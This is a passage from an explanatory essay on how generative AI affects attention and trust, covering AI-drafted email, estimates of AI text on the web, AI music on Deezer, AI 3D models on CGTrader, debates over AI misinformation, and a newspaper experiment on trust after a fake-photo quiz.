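The study also describes tools from 2023 and 2024. Current models can do much more of the weighing themselves, which might remove the problem or replace it with the problem of checking the models' work.

Simon's test explains why a tool that finds good material can still add to its user's work. The average number of sources in FactSet reports rose from 19 to 24. Suppose an analyst needs six minutes to weigh each one. The work then grows from 114 minutes to 144, and the extra half-hour replaces none of the reading the analyst already did. Suppose instead that the tool reads all 24 sources, puts those that agree on one page, and flags four that conflict. The analyst spends 15 minutes on the page and six on each conflict, a total of 39, which is 75 minutes less than the old routine took.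 Xue and colleagues recommend something similar, interfaces that "rank and reconcile" signals.

Those 75 minutes depend on the tool grouping the sources correctly. Xue and colleagues faced the same problem when they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the analysts' reports. They gave it fewer than 2,000 characters at a time to reduce the risk of omissions and recall errors. Two assistants checked 198 of these segments and estimated error rates of about 3 percent for sources, 11 percent for topics and 9 percent for methods. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer ones probably do better, but an analyst with a reputation at stake would still want to look at some of the original sources.

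### Whose priorities

Simon imagined an organisation designing a filter for its own purposes. With a commercial assistant, the company that provides it has partly chosen those purposes, so the assistant can save users hours and still leave out information they need.

Changing a filter's aim changes what people see. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested X feeds that a language model had re-ranked by personal values, and participants could tell them apart from the platform's usual feed. But Popowski and colleagues found that people need help to say what they want, so most will probably accept the default, and the filter's maker will decide whatever they did not think to mention. *Need or Reputation?* examines one such case, in which a model acting as gatekeeper may weigh region, national income or academic status, factors few people would think to mention when instructing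 their email assistant.

Lazar and colleagues want users to control their own agents for this reason. They concede that an agent standing between a person and everything online could also give technology companies finer control over that person's life than a feed does.

### When AI writes the email too

Copilot drafts messages as well as summarising them, so it can save the sender time but take more of the readers'. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people answering email on their phones finished 70 seconds sooner when AI generated the whole reply, but the replies were 77 percent longer. If a reply would otherwise have been 100 words, the extra 77 take each reader about 19 seconds at 240 words a minute, so four or more readers together lose more time than the sender saves.

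Writers don't always save that much time. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote a short essay with AI suggestions finished only 7.5 to 10 percent sooner, partly because they had to evaluate the suggestions. AI rewriting may also make little difference to recipients. In *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026), 121 employees at six companies sent 16,880 emails, some in their own words and some rewritten by GPT-5. Rewriting had no direct effect on how often recipients opened or answered the messages, or how quickly. The trial did not test whether the rewritten messages took longer to read.

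If the recipient also uses AI, nobody has to read the padding. One model expands a short note into a polished message, and another shortens it again, so the reader learns roughly what the original note said, minus any detail lost along the way. It would be simpler to send the note, but Daniel Angus, who studies digital media, doubts that people will. Office email also signals competence and collegiality, and Angus (2026), in *‘Just looping you in’*, argues that making those signals easier to produce won't necessarily make them less important. He expects a kind of mime in which everyone performs sincerity while quietly outsourcing it.

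The Copilot trial cannot show whether this would cancel the savings, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with the tool. It measured the effect of giving one person a filter when most of the people writing to them don't have one. Participants with more colleagues who had Copilot saved about as much time as the others, but even among their close colleagues, only 37 percent had it. To find out what happens when everyone has it, researchers would have to assign it to some whole firms and withhold it from others.

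## How much AI-generated content people see, and what it does to trust

A work email nearly always has a reader because the sender has picked one, but a web page or song may never reach anyone, in which case it takes up no attention. Pessimists and optimists therefore disagree about how much mass-produced material reaches people. They also disagree about whether it weakens trust in what people read.

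### A quarter of web pages

The most careful estimate of how much AI text is on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of the scans that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last scan, about 24 percent of pages with a reasonable amount of text had some text written or edited by a language model. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

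Software that detects AI text makes mistakes in both directions, so Visokay and colleagues corrected for them. Hardly any pages from before 2022 contain AI text, so whatever a detector flags in those older scans is almost certainly a false alarm. Texts of known origin show how often it misses the real thing. To take invented figures, suppose a detector catches 80 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If p is the true share of AI pages, the detector flags

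0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

of all pages. If it flags 23 percent, p works out at 24 percent. The actual model is more elaborate. It lets error rates vary with features such as language and page length, and it puts the true share between 22.9 and 24.4 percent.

This correction works for averages, but it cannot establish whether AI wrote a particular text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

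AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises when many well-linked sites link to a site. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the *Financial Times*, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom tier. The two lowest tiers include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor. Together, these two tiers accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

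Counting pages gives a roofer's page as much weight as the front page of a national newspaper, so it doesn't measure what people read. PageRank allows a rough adjustment, because it can be interpreted as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each site. Averaged over all the scans, that person would spend about 30 percent of the time on the most central tier, which holds only 4 percent of the pages. Weighting the August figures this way lowers the 24 percent to between 15 and 21 percent. The range is wide because the calculation lets three of the middle tiers take any value between the two extremes.

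Readers don't follow links at random, and they spend much of their time in apps and feeds that a web archive covers poorly. Some of these may hold more AI content than the web does. *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) collects estimates that AI content makes up about 20 percent of YouTube videos and over 80 percent of long posts on LinkedIn. These figures are also shares of what people publish, so they are weak evidence of what others watch or read.

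Not all of this material is slop. Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model revised the text, so they include a roofer's page if he used a model to correct his grammar, even though the corrections may make it easier for his customers to read. The share of slop among the pages studied must be below 24 percent, but we can't tell from the study how far below.

### Uploads and listening

A music service can count both the tracks uploaded to it and the tracks people play. The French streaming company Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, according to its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). By June the number had reached about 90,000, which was over half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet AI tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

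Even that figure overstates how much people listen to AI music. Deezer classed up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of streams across its catalogue. In this kind of fraud, bots play tracks repeatedly to generate royalties. If AI tracks have 2 percent of streams and 85 percent of those are fake, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.3 percent of all streams.

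Comparing AI music's share of uploads with its share of streams is an unfair test of whether listeners want it, because the uploads are all new, whereas the streams include decades of famous songs. Most new tracks by human musicians probably find few listeners too. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why few people listen to them. The explanation is plausible, although Deezer sells its detector to other companies and so has an interest in giving it. The 1 to 3 percent share of streams would then largely reflect Deezer's filtering.

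Listeners seem unlikely to filter out AI-generated music by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in November 2025, 97 percent of people failed to tell two AI songs from one real one. A year later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one fully AI-generated track.

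These were different groups of people, and those who move a music library may listen to more music than most. One track is also a low threshold. It is 0.2 percent of a 500-track library, so AI music can reach most listeners and still make up very little of what they hear.

CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that game designers and architects use, has a similar gap. From June 2025 to May 2026, AI-generated models made up 17.6 percent of uploads and 1.1 percent of revenue, according to Fabbaloo's *CGTrader Report Reveals 3D Model Marketplace Trends, AI Performance*. Fortune (2026) gives their share of sales as 2.6 percent. These figures imply that the average AI-generated model sold for about two-fifths the price of the average human-made one.

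Tangermann (2026) goes too far in *The Economy Has Spoken* by taking this as proof that AI-generated goods have almost no value. CGTrader is comparing a year's uploads with sales from a catalogue of over two million models, and its figures depend on how well it can recognise AI models. But its customers do have more reason to be choosy than someone who puts on music while cooking, because they have to build something with what they buy. In its survey, 20 percent said they had tried AI and found it not good enough.

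### Who does the sorting

Even when people consume little AI-generated content, somebody or something has to keep the unwanted material away from them. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026 and excluded them from recommendations. Listening to 30 seconds of each of one day's 90,000 AI tracks would take a person 750 hours. Deezer instead uses software that looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound and that people usually cannot hear.

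This is a good use of a machine by Herbert Simon's test, though people would never have listened to most of those tracks. Deezer reports that the software misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Roughly 90,000 human tracks arrive each day, so it could still wrongly flag several of them daily, and each mistake loses a musician listeners. Deezer also plans a switch that removes AI music from a user's search results. It will cover only fully generated tracks because, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026) reports, music made with some help from AI is harder to detect.

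Bots that stream songs can harm musicians without taking up anyone's time. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other companies pay artists according to their share of total streams. Under that system, undetected bot streams take money from musicians with human listeners. Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it finds before it calculates royalties.

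Buyers on a marketplace do some of the sorting, which sales figures don't measure. If a customer looks at 30 3D models for a minute each before choosing one, and a sixth of them are AI-generated, the customer looks at the AI-generated ones for five minutes and may buy none of them. CGTrader acknowledges that ranking matters more when AI uploads grow faster than AI purchases. CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) shows that over the same year, listings of all kinds grew by 18.5 percent and demand by 5.1 percent, so buyers had more to look through for each model they bought.

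### Does limited attention protect people?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, partly because attention is limited. The internet already held far more false material than anyone could read. Most people saw little of it because they got their news mainly from familiar outlets, and the minority who looked for it could already find plenty. By this reasoning, demand limits how much misinformation people read, so most of the extra AI-generated material would go unread. The scarce attention that Herbert Simon treated as the problem would then help protect people from misinformation.

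They also argue that making fakes more realistic or more personal may add little. People who want to mislead others have long managed with a real photograph and a false caption. A tailored message still has to reach its target, and the evidence they reviewed suggested that tailoring made political messages only slightly more persuasive. Felix Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and again found the predictions of disaster poorly supported.

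Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, start from the same scarcity of attention and reach a gloomier conclusion. They define slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content that people spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that people with too much to weigh notice messages for features that may have nothing to do with truth or usefulness, and that alarm and threat attract attention especially well. Generative AI can produce endless threatening messages and tailor them to each reader. It can also repeat a claim in many versions, and psychologists have found that repetition makes a claim seem truer.

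Both sides could be right about attention. Suppose a reader has time for ten headlines a day and always picks the most alarming. From a pool of 100, those ten are the most alarming tenth. If the pool grows to 1,000 headlines of the same general kind, the ten are the most alarming hundredth. The reader still reads the same number of headlines, and the average headline in the pool is no more alarming, but the ones this person reads are more extreme.

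A second reader, who reads the front page of the same newspaper every morning, would notice no difference. So the disagreement depends heavily on how people choose what to read. Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier have the better evidence, because research on people's habits finds that they encounter misinformation less often than is commonly assumed. Klincewicz and colleagues offer a hypothesis drawn from cognitive science and some early results on personalised persuasion, and they say the effects of repeated exposure need more research. Their worry applies mainly to feeds, where the ranking already favours what holds attention.

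A low average can also hide heavy exposure among a few people. If misinformation makes up 1 percent of a population's news reading, everyone might be reading a little, or one person in 50 might be getting half their news from it. Limited attention caps the total in either case, but it doesn't protect the people who get half their news from misinformation.

### When the usual cues fail

People may trust the news less even if they rarely see a fake, because they know that fakes exist and doubt they could spot one. So and Long think something like this has already happened. They use "SLOP", in capitals, for a condition of society in which AI-generated content is so common and so competent that people can no longer rely on the signs they once used to judge quality and credibility. They think losing the ability to tell competence from an imitation of it matters more than the quantity of content.

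So and Long doubt that detectors will restore that ability. In the evidence they review, detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers of English more than 60 percent of the time on average. People do no better without detectors. People rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones, and their accusations of AI use did not track the features that distinguish AI prose. So and Long want institutions to invest in judgement instead, because the value of a piece depends on who made it, who uses it and why.

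Their paper is a framework for research and contains no new data, and I think it overstates how far the cues have failed. Employers on Freelancer.com lost one cue when AI began writing tailored letters, and turned to the applicant's record instead. The claim is more convincing for a stranger's post or an anonymous review, which has no record to consult. If readers can no longer judge each item, they can adapt by choosing a source and relying on its editors' judgment.

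### A newspaper's quiz about fake pictures

An experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, tested whether people do this. In February and March 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues invited subscribers and a small share of website visitors to take a short quiz (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). Of the 17,199 people who took it, 16,195 were subscribers.

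Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw three pairs of photographs and had to say which pictures were AI-generated. The others saw similar photographs and had to name the countries they showed. The AI quiz was meant to be humbling, and people got 28 percent of its questions right, compared with 88 percent in the country quiz.

The AI quiz increased people's worry about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and slightly reduced their trust in every outlet and platform they were asked about. In the abstract of their 2025 working paper, Campante and colleagues reported that trust in the news overall fell by 0.1 standard deviations, but their 2026 slides give 0.05. The difference may arise because the regression results in the slides imply a fall of about 0.09 for the combined index and nearer 0.05 for most individual outlets. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself fell by a tiny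 amount, 0.019 points on a scale where the average was 2.9 out of 3, though the sample was large enough to detect it.

Even so, people read the newspaper more afterward. Campante and colleagues could track about 6,000 of them on its website. In the three days after the quiz, those who had tried to spot the fakes made 2.5 percent more daily visits than the others, or roughly one extra visit per person every nine days. The difference shrank over the following weeks. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher among those who had tried to spot the fakes, and their cancellation rate was about a third lower. Few people cancelled in either group, so the gap comes to fewer than 40 subscribers out of some 3,000.

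Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers care how accurate a source is compared with the alternatives. Generative AI adds Δ to the typical error in what most sources report, but a careful newspaper can check material before printing it, so its error rises by only α × Δ, where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the newspaper's error starts at 2 and a social media feed's at 6, with Δ = 4 and α = 0.5. The newspaper's error rises to 4 and the feed's to 10. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less, but its accuracy advantage over the feed has grown from 4 to 6, so they have more reason to read it.

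If that is correct, a trusted source becomes more valuable as fakes multiply, because it spares readers some checking. The experiment recorded visits to one website but did not measure how much checking readers were spared. It also can't show whether people cut back on other news or added these visits to everything else they read.

The effect on attitudes may not last or replicate. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no significant effect on worry or trust. The quiz also came from the newspaper, which may have looked helpful because it was warning its readers, and one of the researchers works there. Learning from a quiz that fakes are hard to spot is also different from living among fakes for years.

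The largest gap in the evidence is about people who don't read a newspaper like this one. Nearly all the participants already paid for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. People with no such source could respond to the same lesson by trusting nothing or by looking elsewhere. Rasul (2025) notes that people who grow sceptical of the news media tend to turn to alternative channels, which may do less fact-checking. Even within the experiment, the quiz worried light readers of the newspaper about as much as heavy readers, but only the heavy readers came back more often.
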